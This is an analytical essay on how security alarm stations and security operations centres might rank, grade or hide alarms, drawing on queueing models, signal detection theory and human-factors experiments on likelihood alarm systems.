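Analysts in security operations centres, who watch computer networks for attacks, have a problem more like that of an alarm station. Most of their alerts are false, and a score can estimate which ones come from a real attack. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites observations of one centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01 per cent were true attacks. Nobody could read that many, so it matters a great deal which alerts analysts read first.

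*Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) tests a way of ranking alerts that uses simple statistics instead of machine learning. An alert scores higher if the same computer has produced many alerts within about a minute, or several different kinds within about an hour. The score also depends on the alert's severity and, with less weight, on whether alerts of its kind are rare or irregular. The researchers applied this method to eight sets of alerts. All the sets included staged attacks, and nearly all came from test networks with simulated users. For each set, they chose the weights using only the other seven.

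They then asked what would happen if analysts had time for only the top tenth of the list. In one set, 44 of 9,186 alerts were true, and the combined score put 43 of them in the top tenth, compared with about 29 for severity alone. In another, 51 of 1,819 alerts were true, and the combined score put 50 of them in the top tenth, compared with about eight for severity. In each set, the analysts would have avoided 90 per cent of the reading but missed one true alert.

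Both figures are necessary to judge a ranking. As *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) points out, a system that dismissed every alert would leave the analysts with no work and miss every attack. But even together, the two figures overstate how well this method would work at a guarded site. The 44 true alerts came from a single staged attack in many steps, and an analyst who saw 43 of them would hardly miss the attack. If an intruder set off only one sensor, a score that rises with the number and variety of nearby alarms would put that alarm near the bottom.

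Much of the method's success also depends on a delay. Its best version uses the alerts that come after an event as well as those before it, which with a one-hour window means waiting 30 minutes. Uetz and colleagues also tried a version that uses only earlier alerts and can rank an alert at once. The chance that a true alert outranked a false one, averaged over the eight sets, fell from 92 to 75 per cent, hardly better than the 72 per cent for severity alone. In the set with 51 true alerts, it fell from nearly 100 to 60 per cent, where 50 is chance. Half an hour may be tolerable in a field where identifying and containing a breach takes 241 days, a figure that *CORTEX* (2025) quotes from IBM, but it would make the ranking useless at a perimeter fence.

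Ranking is also in everyday use. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) describes the system that ranks incidents (groups of related alerts) in Microsoft Defender, a security product with tens of thousands of customers. Security experts reviewed the queues of 1,000 organisations without seeing the system's ranking and chose the incidents that deserved attention first. The system's top ten agreed with the experts' choice 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for sorting by severity and 13.7 per cent for sorting by time. Users kept the system's order in 97.4 per cent of sessions.

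This is good evidence that a ranking can work better than order of arrival in practice, but the system ranks incidents by urgency, not by whether they are genuine, so a real attack of little consequence may rightly rank low. Freitas and colleagues did not measure how many attacks analysts missed because of a low rank. The high rate at which users kept the order supports the ranking but also carries a risk, because people who rarely change a ranking will rarely move an incident that it has misplaced.

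A poor ranking can be worse than none. In one test in *CT0* (2026), a small, fast language model ranked about 47,000 groups of alerts, and the analysts had time for a quarter of them. The model's top quarter contained 6.0 per cent of the groups that belonged to an attack. Choosing at random would have found about 25 per cent, and putting the groups with the most alerts first found 42.4 per cent. The test was hard because the model had little to go on apart from the type of alert and a rough count, but the result still shows why a site should check a classifier's ranking against order of arrival, using its own alarms, before it lets the classifier decide what the operator sees first.

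*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (2025) describes a system that hides alerts by closing those that look harmless. In a real security operations centre, it reduced the alerts that analysts saw by 61 per cent over six months, with a false negative rate of 1.36 per cent. A ranked list would have kept the closed alerts at the bottom of the queue, where analysts could have reached some of them on slow days.

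### What a low rank costs at a guarded site

An intrusion can be over in minutes, and the response force has to arrive before the intruder finishes. Every second an alarm waits in the queue leaves the force less time to get there. An operator who opens the alarm ten minutes late can still see recorded video of someone climbing the fence, but the person is no longer there.

The order of alarms hardly matters when few arrive. Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* describes an experiment in which students performed almost equally well at every rate from one to ten alarms in ten minutes. At 20 alarms in ten minutes, their performance fell significantly, and grouping the alarms by priority improved it by about 40 per cent.

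When alarms do queue, ranking shortens the wait for some by lengthening it for others. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, modelled this for radiology. In one of their scenarios, software moves brain scans to the front of the queue if they seem to show a blocked artery, but no software does this for a certain kind of bleeding. Patients with a blocked artery wait less and those with bleeding wait more, and both effects grow as the department gets busier. Beyond a certain rate, false positives reduce the time saved for patients with a blocked artery and raise the average delay for those with bleeding from under 15 minutes to about 50.

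The same queueing theory applies to an alarm station. Let *s* be the average time for an assessment, ρ the share of the operator's time that all the alarms take up, and *h* the share that the high-ranked alarms take up. If alarms arrive at random, assessment times vary at random around *s* (following an exponential distribution), and a single operator finishes each alarm before starting another, the average waits are

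Order of arrival = ρs / (1 − ρ)

High-ranked alarm = ρs / (1 − h)

Low-ranked alarm = ρs / ((1 − h)(1 − ρ))

In the table, each alarm takes 45 seconds to assess, as in the model by Bandlow and colleagues, so one operator can assess at most 1,920 alarms a day. Half of the alarms are ranked high and half low.

| Alarms a day | Average wait in order of arrival | Average wait if ranked high | Average wait if ranked low |
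|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 11 seconds | 10 seconds | 13 seconds |
| 1,152 | 68 seconds | 39 seconds | 96 seconds |
| 1,728 | 6 min 45 s | 74 seconds | 12 min 16 s |
| 2,400 | grows without limit | 2 minutes | grows without limit |

At 384 alarms a day, ranking gains a site almost nothing and barely delays a genuine alarm with a low score. At 1,728 a day, a genuine alarm reaches the operator more than five minutes sooner than it would in order of arrival if it ranks high, and more than five minutes later if it ranks low. If the intruder needs only ten minutes, the low-ranked alarm has become a joint miss, even though the operator eventually looks at it. A full ranking spreads the waits further, and by the same theory the lowest-scoring alarm would wait more than an hour on average.

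The best argument for ranking is the last row, where alarms arrive faster than the operator can clear them. If the operator takes them in order of arrival, the wait for every alarm, genuine or not, keeps growing. With ranking, only the lower half backs up, and the operator still reaches the upper half in about two minutes. (The operator is always busy, so ρ is set to 1 in the formula for high-ranked alarms.) A site that expects such nights, and whose classifier rarely gives an intruder a low score, would be much safer with a ranked queue than with an unsorted one.

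The classifier may also be least reliable on those nights. Heavy rain sets off sensors and spoils the video, so a real intruder could receive a lower score just when the operator has time for only the highest-scoring alarms. Intruders can choose to come in bad weather, and they can also lengthen the queue with decoys. Uetz and colleagues consider an attacker who sets off high-scoring alerts elsewhere as a distraction, and argue that this would work just as well without ranking. That is true of decoys that come before the real alarm. But decoys that come afterwards can delay it only in a ranked queue, where they go ahead of it if they score higher, and not in a queue ordered by arrival.

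A site could move any alarm to the top of the queue once it had waited for, say, two minutes. On most nights this would prevent the longest delays, with little delay to the other alarms. In a severe overload, however, alarms would reach the two-minute limit faster than the operator could clear them. The operator would then be handling alarms in roughly the order they arrived, and the site would need a second operator.

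## The case for showing every alarm with a graded likelihood

Unlike a rank, a grade shows the operator how likely each alarm is to be genuine. This is more information than a plain alarm gives, so an operator who combines it with the video should judge better. Grades also show a busy operator which alarms deserve the most attention. Laboratory experiments support this second benefit better than the first, although people in several of them mainly wasted less effort on harmless events and did not clearly miss fewer genuine ones.

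### Where the idea came from

An ordinary alarm system measures the strength of the evidence for a problem but reports only whether it passed a threshold. *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, 1988) proposed coding the likelihood of the event into the alert. In the paper's experiment, people performed a tracking task while monitoring a display of numbers for a signal. A simulated monitoring system helped with the numbers by giving alerts on a four-level scale, from no signal to an urgent alarm.

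Later researchers disagree about what the results show. Clark and Bustamante (2008), in *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays*, cite them as evidence that graded alerts improve performance on both tasks without taking up more attention. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, point out that graded alerts did better than ordinary ones only when the workload was high, and gave no extra help with the other task. Only four people took part, too few to settle much either way, but the experiment is important because it gave later researchers a design to test.

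### Combining a score with the operator's judgement

A grade could help the operator interpret the video. In the first section's example, 29 of 68 alarms were genuine, so an operator who sees a plain alarm should start from odds of 29 to 39. Suppose the video shows a vague shape in the rain, which is three times as likely to appear when there is an intruder as when there is not. The operator should multiply the odds by three, which makes the chance of an intruder 69 per cent. With the same video, a high-grade alarm starts from odds of 14 to 2 and ends at a 95 per cent chance, while a low-grade one starts from 6 to 28 and ends at 39 per cent.

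Signal detection theory puts an upper limit on this benefit. Assume that the classifier's score and the operator's impression of the video both follow the bell-shaped curves described earlier, with the same spread for genuine and harmless events, and that the two make their errors independently. Put the centres of each detector's curves at d′/2 for genuine events and −d′/2 for harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The best way to combine the two readings, *x*₁ and *x*₂, is to add them after weighting each by its detector's sensitivity:

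Combined evidence = d′₁*x*₁ + d′₂*x*₂

On average, this sum is higher for genuine events than for harmless ones by d′₁² + d′₂². Its variance is also d′₁² + d′₂², because the variances of independent readings add up. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives the sensitivity of the pair:

Joint d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

Two detectors with a d′ of 1.7 can therefore reach about 2.4 together.

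A plain alarm can't achieve this, because an event that barely passes the threshold looks the same to the operator as one that far exceeds it. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, worked out how much a person can gain from such a yes-or-no cue. The person should demand less evidence of their own after an alarm and more when there is none. In one of their examples, the best threshold for the person's own evidence is −0.69 without an aid, −1.32 after an alarm and 0.31 after silence. The person has only these two adjustments to choose from, however strong or weak the aid's evidence was. Meyer and Kuchar computed the best possible result for many pairs of sensitivities and found that a simple formula comes close to all of them:

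Joint d′ with a yes-or-no cue ≈ √(d′₁² + d′₂² − 0.3d′₁d′₂)

For two detectors at 1.7, this gives about 2.2. The table converts these values into missed events, assuming the site can respond to 5 per cent of harmless events. The last row is for a classifier and an operator whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, as might happen if both judge the same video.

| What the operator has to go on | Joint d′ | Genuine events missed |
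|---|---|---|
| Own judgement alone | 1.7 | 48% |
| Own judgement and a yes-or-no cue | 2.2 | 28% |
| Own judgement and a full score | 2.4 | 22% |
| The same, with correlated errors | 2.0 | 38% |

Most of the improvement comes from having a second detector, and passing on its full score adds less. A label with three or four well-chosen grades would fall between the second and third rows. Correlated errors could reduce the improvement by more than grading adds to it, so a site may benefit more from giving the classifier a different sensor to work from than from refining its labels.

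The benefit also depends on how closely the person and the aid match in sensitivity. Meyer and Kuchar calculate that a person whose own d′ is 1, given a yes-or-no cue from an aid whose d′ is 2, can raise the joint d′ only to 2.06. A full score would raise it to 2.24. Both figures assume that the person gives the cue exactly the right weight. The experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review show that people usually don't, much as Wiczorek and Meyer found with their product-sorting aid.

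Graded cues have not solved this problem. In Bartlett and McCarley (2017), *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, participants judged whether blue or orange dots were more common in an image. The split was about 52 to 48, so the task was hard. An automated aid that was right 93 per cent of the time gave its answer either alone or with an estimate of how strong the evidence was. Performance was similar in both cases and far below the theoretical limit. Bartlett and McCarley compared the results with seven models of joint decision-making, including one in which the person and the aid settle each disagreement by coin toss. The two least efficient models fitted best.

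The same researchers then tried to present the evidence in a more helpful form. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2019), the aid showed its confidence as a raw value, a likelihood ratio, a rating, a verbal expression, or a verbal expression paired with a visual one. The format made no notable difference.

These results are a serious problem for the argument from information, because the dot task closely matches its assumptions. They are less of a problem for the argument from attention, because participants judged one image at a time and had no other work, so a grade could not help them decide where to look.

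### Acting on a label, with and without a check

Wiczorek and Manzey tested graded alarms on 60 participants who had too much to do. In the simulated chemical plant described earlier, each participant had to make a decision about a container every eight seconds while also calculating orders for chemicals. Each correct order earned 1.5 points, and each wrong decision about a container, either a miss or an unnecessary repair, lost two.

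Every participant's system raised the same 68 alerts for every 100 containers, 29 of them genuine. With the binary system, all 68 were red alarms. The three-stage system (the green "ok" light is one of the stages) divided them into 16 red alarms, 14 of them genuine, and 52 amber warnings, 15 of them genuine. An amber warning meant that the product was "possibly" too heavy. Half the participants with each system could also open a picture of the container before deciding. The picture showed 15 green marks if the container was good and 16 if it was faulty, so anyone who counted carefully could be certain.

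Without the picture, people with the binary system answered about 70 per cent of their alarms. People with the three-stage system answered 99 per cent of the red alarms and 31 per cent of the amber warnings, which came to 47 per cent of all alerts. They also made significantly fewer wrong decisions.

Wiczorek and Manzey write that misses and false alarms both fell, but they measured only the total of the two, and the response rates suggest that only false alarms fell. Participants had only the alert to go on, so they must have answered genuine and harmless alerts of the same colour at about the same rate. On that basis, people with the binary system answered about 20 genuine alerts and 27 harmless ones. People with the three-stage system answered about 19 genuine alerts and 13 harmless ones, so they made about half as many unnecessary repairs and missed almost the same number of genuine alerts.

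With the picture, errors fell sharply in both groups, and the two systems no longer differed. People with the binary system checked 92 per cent of their alarms and acted on 1 per cent without checking. Those with the three-stage system treated amber warnings the same way, but checked only 37 per cent of red alarms and acted on the other 63 per cent without checking. They also completed more orders than people with the binary system, with or without the picture. Wiczorek and Manzey conclude that checking slowed the other task only for people with binary alarms. However, they found no statistically significant difference between the systems in how much checking slowed that task, so the safer conclusion is that graded alerts left more time for other work in general.

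This version of the experiment is closer to a central alarm station, where the operator has video. It suggests that grading would not reduce errors there but would save the operator some time, though even that saving may not carry over. By the reported rates, participants with the three-stage system made about 54 checks per 100 containers, and those with the binary system made about 63. The whole difference came from red alarms that the three-stage group acted on without checking. An alarm station operator would seldom do that, because the response force needs to know what the video shows. Grading would therefore save time at a guarded site only if the operator spent less time on low-grade alarms, which the participants did not do when they could check.

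On average, participants also reported more trust in the three-stage system than in the binary one. Wiczorek and Manzey had predicted this because they thought people would see a false red alarm as a mistake, but not a warning that something was "possibly" wrong. If they are right, operators might keep listening to a graded system through many nuisance alarms. But among people who could check, trust in the three-stage system fell during the session while trust in the binary system rose slightly. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that this was because people with the three-stage system mostly checked warnings, which were usually harmless, and skipped many of the red alarms that would have shown the system to be right. Operators at a guarded site would have a similar experience on almost every shift.

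### How many grades, and what they should state

The experiment behind the 100-event example directly tested whether more stages help. After a practice session, Wiczorek and colleagues told the students what share of each kind of alert was genuine. The students then answered the 68 alerts as follows.

| System | Red alarms answered | Amber warnings answered | Yellow warnings answered | All alerts answered |
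|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 38 of 68 | – | – | 38 of 68 |
| Three-stage | 16 of 16 | – | 12 of 52 | 28 of 68 |
| Four-stage | 16 of 16 | 12 of 18 | 1 of 34 | 29 of 68 |

Students with the four-stage system made the fewest wrong decisions and those with the binary system the most. The improvement came from responding to fewer false alarms, as students with either graded system repaired significantly fewer good containers. The three groups did not differ significantly in the number of misses or, unlike in Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment, in the number of orders completed.

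This result is awkward for anyone protecting nuclear material, since misses are the errors that matter most. But it doesn't prove that grading has no effect on misses. Judging by the response rates, students with the binary system answered about 16 of the 29 genuine alerts, compared with about 17 for three stages and 20 for four. With about 15 students in each group, a real difference of that size could easily fail to reach significance.

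The students answered nearly every red alarm, most amber warnings and almost no yellow ones, so they seem to have treated yellow much like green. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that the students may have reduced the four stages to two, in which case a binary system with a stricter threshold might work just as well. Zirk and colleagues later tested this.

A fifth stage seems to add nothing. *The more the better* (Balaud and Manzey, 2015) compared systems with three, four and five stages in an experiment with 48 participants. Participants made a higher percentage of correct decisions with four or five stages than with three, but the difference between four and five was not significant. There is little reason to show the operator more than a few grades, even if the classifier produces a score to three decimal places.

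What a label states also matters. In *Not all information is equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2019) had 60 participants keep a simulated swarm of drones on course while looking for people in the drones' photographs, with help from an imperfect automatic detector. Some participants learned how often the detector was right overall, others learned its predictive values, and the rest learned its hit and correct rejection rates. This last group relied on the detector less appropriately and scored lower than the others.

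Du and colleagues had expected this, because converting a hit rate into a predictive value requires people to account for how rare genuine events are, which they find very difficult. A useful label would therefore give the share of past alarms of that grade that were genuine. However, the participants in this experiment received figures for the detector as a whole, not for each alert.

### Engine alarms that were mostly false

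In the chemical plant, almost half of the alerts were genuine and a miss was no worse than a false alarm. *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals* (Bustamante and Bliss, 2005) used conditions closer to those of an alarm station. Thirty students carried out two tasks from a flight simulation while an alarm system monitored the engines. Each 30-minute session had 100 alarms, 18 of them genuine. Students responded to an alarm by opening the engine readings to check for a fault, much as an operator opens the video. They lost three points for ignoring a genuine alarm and one point for opening the readings for a false one.

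Each student worked one session with binary alarms and one with graded alarms. The graded system gave 16 red "danger" alarms, 14 of them genuine, and 84 yellow "warning" alarms, only four of them genuine. With binary alarms, the students opened the readings for 56 per cent of genuine alarms and 54 per cent of false ones, so they hardly distinguished between the two. With graded alarms, the figures were 80 and 27 per cent. The advantage for genuine alarms was greatest when the students were busiest. *Using Signal Detection Theory to Examine the Effects of Workload* (Bustamante, 2005), a thesis that appears to describe the same experiment, reports that students also did better overall at the engine-monitoring task with the graded system.

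This is the best evidence that grading can reduce misses. The students looked into about 14 genuine alarms per session instead of 10, and opened the readings for only half as many false ones. But they had an unusually good alarm system, with a d′ of almost 4. It gave a red alarm for 14 of the 18 genuine problems, whereas the three-stage system in the chemical plant gave one for only 14 of the 29 problems it detected.

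Clark and Bustamante used similar flight tasks with 40 students and varied how often the alarms were genuine. When only 10 per cent of alarms were genuine, students with graded alarms scored 0.77 for accuracy, compared with 0.51 for those with binary alarms, where 0.5 means that they could not tell genuine alarms from false ones. When 90 per cent were genuine, both groups answered nearly every alarm, and the grades made no difference. The result at 10 per cent is encouraging for guarded sites, where nearly all alarms are false, although the share of genuine alarms at any such site would be far lower than 10 per cent.

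Not every experiment has favoured grading. Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from a three-level alert over a two-level one in a simulated air traffic control task. Wiczorek and Manzey doubt that this was a fair test, because the levels showed how far apart two aircraft were rather than how likely the alert was to be right. The objection is reasonable, but some commercial products also use levels that don't show likelihood alone. A label such as "high priority" may combine likelihood with urgency or with the importance of the building, and the experiments on likelihood alarm systems provide little evidence about such labels.

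### Crying wolf at the lowest grade

Critics of grading argue that it only moves the cry wolf effect to the lowest grade. Wiczorek and Manzey accept this. In their experiment without checking, people answered 70 per cent of plain alarms but only 31 per cent of amber warnings, so a genuine event given an amber warning was less than half as likely to get a response as it would have been with a plain alarm. In the experiment with four stages, the students ignored 33 of the 34 yellow warnings. The same happened with the engine alarms, where the students must have opened the readings for only about a quarter of the false yellow alarms and had no way of knowing that the four genuine ones were different.

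Grading therefore helps with genuine events that score high and harms those that score low. Let *h* be the share of genuine alarms that receive the high grade. Grading increases the number that get a response if

*h* × (response rate to high grade) + (1 − *h*) × (response rate to low grade) > response rate to plain alarms

With the rates from Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment, grades reduce misses only if *h* is more than about 57 per cent. Their system's *h* was 48 per cent, which is why the grades did not reduce misses. In the engine experiment, *h* was 78 per cent and had to be more than about 41 per cent, if the students answered all the red alarms. These thresholds are only rough guides, because real response rates would change with the reliability of each grade. Still, a site considering graded labels should find out what share of staged intrusions its classifier puts in the top grade.

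Supporters of grading reply that if people are going to ignore some alarms, it is best that they ignore those in the lowest grade, which are the least likely to be genuine. The students who ignored yellow warnings were making a sensible choice, because only 18 per cent of the warnings were genuine and a miss carried the same penalty as an unnecessary repair. But the choice stops being sensible once a miss is about five times as bad as a false response, and at a nuclear site it is surely much worse than that. Supporters also assume that chance decides an intruder's score, when a careful intruder may be aiming for the lowest grade.

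The other reply is that an alarm with a low grade is still on the screen, where the operator can check it. This is the main advantage over hiding, and the evidence for it is good as long as checking is easy. When Wiczorek and Manzey's participants could open the picture, they checked 92 per cent of amber warnings and the same proportion of plain alarms.

It might do so if checking took more effort. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, found that graded alarms had no benefit over binary ones once checking took more effort. The experiments on the cry wolf effect showed that people also check less when they have a third task to do. An operator in a storm may have several alarms waiting, each with poor video, and would then have good reason to leave the lowest-grade alarms unchecked.

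The operator may also open the video but look at it less carefully. Meyer and Kuchar mention an experiment suggesting that people may be better at telling signals from noise after an alert than without one, perhaps because they pay more attention. If a low grade has the opposite effect, the operator will be less able to recognize a genuine alarm that the classifier has wrongly graded low. None of the experiments on graded alarms tested this, because participants in the chemical plant task could be certain of the answer once they opened the picture.

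At worst, an operator ignores every low-grade alarm and misses the same events as if the system had hidden them. As with ranking, the number missed may depend on how busy the night is. A site could encourage checking by playing the recorded video automatically when a low-grade alarm arrives, so that the operator only has to watch for a few seconds.

Grading could do worse than hiding if the low-grade alarms made the operator less responsive to the higher-grade ones. In the four-stage group, students answered 28 of the 34 red and amber alerts, which implies that they caught about 20 of the 23 genuine events among those alerts. The earlier estimates for an operator who sees only those 34 alerts, without grades, were 16 and 23. Whether grading beats hiding therefore depends partly on how people would respond to a shorter list of more reliable alarms.

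## Which design leaves the fewest events missed

In the experiment that comes closest to comparing hiding and grading directly, people missed the fewest events when the system withheld its weaker alarms. However, they could not check the alarms, and results are less favourable to hiding when people can see the evidence themselves. None of these experiments tested ranking, because events came at a steady pace and never formed a queue to sort.

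### A strict threshold against three and four stages

The students who ignored nearly every yellow warning in the four-stage experiment might have done just as well with a strict binary system. Zirk and colleagues tested this with 60 students in the same simulated chemical plant and analysed the results of 59.

As before, d′ was 1.7 and 30 per cent of the containers were faulty. Three of the four systems raised the same 68 alerts per 100 containers: one as a single kind of alarm, one in two grades and one in three. The fourth, the strict binary system, raised an alarm for the 34 containers that the four-stage system marked red or amber and hid the 34 marked yellow.

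The procedure was also much the same. The students lost the same number of points for a miss as for a needless repair, and they could not inspect a container.

The strict system had about seven misses built in, compared with one for each of the others. Its users nevertheless missed significantly fewer faulty containers than the users of any other system. The four-stage system came second, the lenient binary system third and the three-stage system last, but the differences among these three could be due to chance. Users of the strict system also made the fewest needless repairs, although the differences fell just short of significance. The choice of system had no effect on the ordering task.

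Students' compliance with the alarm systems explains the result. All the students with the strict system had the same numbers of misses and needless repairs, so they must have answered every alarm and done nothing when there was none. Most students with the lenient binary system answered only some alarms, and so ignored many genuine ones.

Participants in this experiment could not separate faulty containers from good ones better than the machine did, because its signal was their only information. They could match the machine's d′ only by following the signal consistently. Users of the strict system did so, and connecting the alarm directly to the repair button would have produced the same result.

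The mean ranks that Zirk and colleagues report imply that between six and 12 of the 44 people with the other systems missed no more faulty containers than the strict group. They had presumably answered nearly every alert, since anyone who answered all 68 would have missed only one faulty container. The strict threshold helped on average because most people leave more alerts unanswered.

A stricter threshold has not always reduced misses. Wiczorek and colleagues cite an earlier experiment from the same research group in which the stricter threshold made people comply more readily but did not change the overall number of misses.

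### Counting the joint misses

Zirk and colleagues analysed misses by rank, which shows the order of the systems but not how many events a site would miss with each. The table below gives estimates, calculated by applying the response rates that Wiczorek and colleagues measured in 2014 to the running example of 100 events, 30 of them genuine. Neither paper reports these figures. The calculation assumes that people answered genuine and harmless alerts of the same colour equally often, and that users of the strict system answered every alarm, as they did in the later experiment.

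With four stages, for example, students answered all 14 genuine events marked red, about six of the nine marked amber and almost none of the six marked yellow. About nine genuine alerts therefore went unanswered, and one more event never set off an alert.

| System | Genuine events shown but ignored | Genuine events never shown | Joint misses | Needless responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, low threshold | 13 | 1 | 14 | 22 |
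| Three-stage | 11–12 | 1 | 12–13 | 10–11 |
| Four-stage | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Binary, high threshold | 0 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

The estimates agree fairly well with Zirk and colleagues' results. They imply a d′ for person and machine together of about 0.6 with the low-threshold binary system, 1.2 with three stages, 1.6 with four and 1.7 with the high threshold, which is the same order as in the experiment. The one discrepancy is that the three-stage system has slightly fewer misses than the low-threshold binary system in these estimates, but had slightly more in the experiment.

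With hiding, users thus miss about three fewer events in 30 than with the best graded system. The total number of wrong decisions is almost the same (18 with the high threshold and 19 with four stages), so users of the two systems would have earned about the same under the experiment's scoring rule. A site guarding nuclear material would prefer the three fewer misses, even if it meant two more needless responses.

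None of the seven events missed with the high-threshold system appeared on the screen, while about nine of the ten missed with four stages appeared as warnings that the operator ignored. This made no difference in the chemical plant, because a container was gone after six seconds. In an alarm station, a colleague might notice the warning, or a second alarm from the next zone might send the operator back to it. If that happened with three of the nine, hiding alarms would no longer result in fewer missed events.

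### Two stages out of four

Ten of the 14 students with the four-stage system ignored at least 90% of the yellow warnings, just as they ignored green lights. Half of the group answered at least 90% of the amber warnings, just as they answered red alarms. Zirk and colleagues conclude that many users treated the system much like a binary one with a strict threshold. The students could have matched the strict group by doing this perfectly, but some kept ignoring a share of the amber warnings.

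Those amber warnings account for the whole difference between the two systems in the table. Users of the strict system answered all nine of the genuine events marked amber, while users of the other system ignored about three of them. The six genuine events marked yellow hardly matter, because one group never saw them and the other ignored them.

This suggests that the strict system may have prevented the three misses by merging the red and amber alarms rather than by hiding the weak ones. It differed from the four-stage system in that it dropped the yellow warnings and gave red and amber events the same signal. Amber warnings were right half the time, and people responded accordingly. When the same events came under the combined signal, which was right 69 per cent of the time, everyone responded to them.

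The experiment can't separate the two effects, but it suggests a design that none of the four systems used. A site could divide the alarms at the hiding threshold, showing the upper 34 as plain alarms and the lower 34 as low-likelihood warnings. If operators answered all of the first group and ignored all of the second, they would have seven joint misses, as with hiding, but six of the missed events would still be on the screen.

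Operators who ignore many warnings might also start to ignore alarms. Wiczorek and colleagues' results are mildly reassuring, because their three-stage group ignored 40 of 52 warnings and still responded to every red alarm. However, those alarms were correct 88 per cent of the time, and a merged class would be less reliable.

Zirk and colleagues don't recommend strict binary systems without reservation either. They doubt that developers would build a system prone to misses, since developers could be held responsible for the events it didn't report, and they call the four-stage system a good compromise. They mention medicine as an exception, where a patient's condition tends to worsen over time, so a strict threshold delays an alarm but doesn't prevent it.

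An intrusion may resemble this if the intruder has to pass several sensors. In the example, about 21 per cent of genuine alarms fall in the hidden band. If three sensors produced independent scores, the chance of all three alarms being hidden would be about 1 per cent. But the scores would seldom be independent, because whatever makes an intruder hard to recognize at the outer fence, such as a slow crawl or heavy rain, will often make the intruder hard to recognize at the inner one too.

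### More grades, and other ways of showing them

If people reduce four grades to two, adding more grades should help little, and most experiments support this. Zirk and colleagues describe a 1991 experiment in which people classified shapes as friend or foe, helped by either a binary system or a graded one with four, six or eight levels. People did better with the four-level and eight-level systems than with the binary one, but no graded system was better than another.

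The evidence that four stages are better than three is mixed. Wiczorek and colleagues, and later Balaud and Manzey, found that a fourth stage increased the percentage of correct decisions, but Zirk and colleagues found no significant difference. A higher percentage of correct decisions also does not show that people missed fewer events. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey varied the proportions of the different alert types and found no effect on performance.

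*Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulator* (Ragsdale, Lew and colleagues, 2012) reports the most favourable result for grading in a nuclear setting. Sixty university students kept a simulated water system running while they watched alarms for two faults, a steam line break and a ruptured steam generator tube. To judge an alarm, they acknowledged it and looked at an indicator that turned red if the fault was real. When both faults occurred at once, the indicator for the tube rupture could mislead them.

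Half of the two-state alarms were genuine. The three-state system divided its alerts into "Alarm", which was right 90 per cent of the time, and "Warning", which was right 10 per cent of the time. Ragsdale and colleagues scored sensitivity on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Students scored 0.92 with three states and 0.47 with two when deciding which alarms for the steam line break deserved a response. The three-state system had a smaller advantage when students diagnosed the faults, with scores of 0.97 against 0.92 for the steam line break and 0.76 against 0.66 for the tube rupture.

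Few classifiers could supply such informative grades. Since half of all alerts were genuine under both systems, the figures imply that 90 per cent of genuine alerts carried the top grade, compared with 48 per cent in the chemical plant. Ragsdale and colleagues also report that students tended not to respond to warnings, and that with three-state alarms they were more inclined to conclude that there was no steam line break. That inclination can produce more misses even when sensitivity rises, and the paper does not report misses separately.

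In one combination of alarm types, students who ignored the warning for the first fault and skipped its indicators also found it harder to judge the alarm for the second. Similarly, a security operator who dismisses a low-grade alarm at the outer fence could lack the context to judge a later one at the door.

Where a system displays its confidence seems to matter more than the format it uses. Bartlett and McCarley found that people's performance was similar and mediocre whether confidence was shown as numbers, ratings or words. But in *Selective Access to Decision Support as a Function of Event Uncertainty* (Ben Yaakov, McCarley and Meyer, 2025), placement made a difference. People classified images and could ask an aid for help each time. The aid gave a yes-or-no cue beside the image, a likelihood beside the image, or a likelihood built into the image itself. People were most accurate with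 the built-in likelihood. When the likelihood was beside the image, they asked for it less often than for the yes-or-no cue and did worse, although it contained more information.

This is useful for an alarm station, where the evidence is already visual. A coloured outline around the moving object in the video would put the grade where the operator is looking, whereas a coloured label in an alarm list would resemble the arrangement that did worst.

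### X-ray images with the "safe" ones hidden

Of the experiments covered here, only Zhou's, published in July 2026, included a security task, images that people could inspect, graded advice and a version that hid what the machine classified as safe. Students at Tsinghua University in Beijing had nine seconds to search each X-ray image of baggage for knives, guns, scissors and cutters. 30% of the images contained a forbidden item.

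In the binary version, the machine labelled each image "Danger" or "Safe". The likelihood version added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain classifications. The automated decision version used the binary labels but dimmed and hid the images labelled "Safe", so the students only had to recheck the rest. Each student used all three versions, with a machine that was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time.

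Zhou's binary version amounts to grading with two grades, and the likelihood version to grading with four. The binary version is not hiding, because students saw every image, including those labelled "Safe", and could overrule the machine.

Students using the most reliable machine did badly when it gave four likelihood grades. The machine alone had a d′ of 2.56, but the students reached only 1.87, about what Zhou estimates most of them could have managed unaided. Students given two grades did about 11 per cent better than the machine, which implies a d′ of about 2.8. If each had stopped 10 per cent of harmless bags, students with four grades would have missed about eight of the 30 forbidden items, the machine alone about three, and students with two grades about two.

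Zhou suggests that the extra messages caused stress and confusion once the machine was nearly always right. The findings of Ben Yaakov and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that the label and its colour bar were at the bottom of the screen, away from the image. The result could also be partly chance, since only 18 students took part, six at each level of reliability, and there was no significant difference between two grades and four at 70 and 80 per cent.

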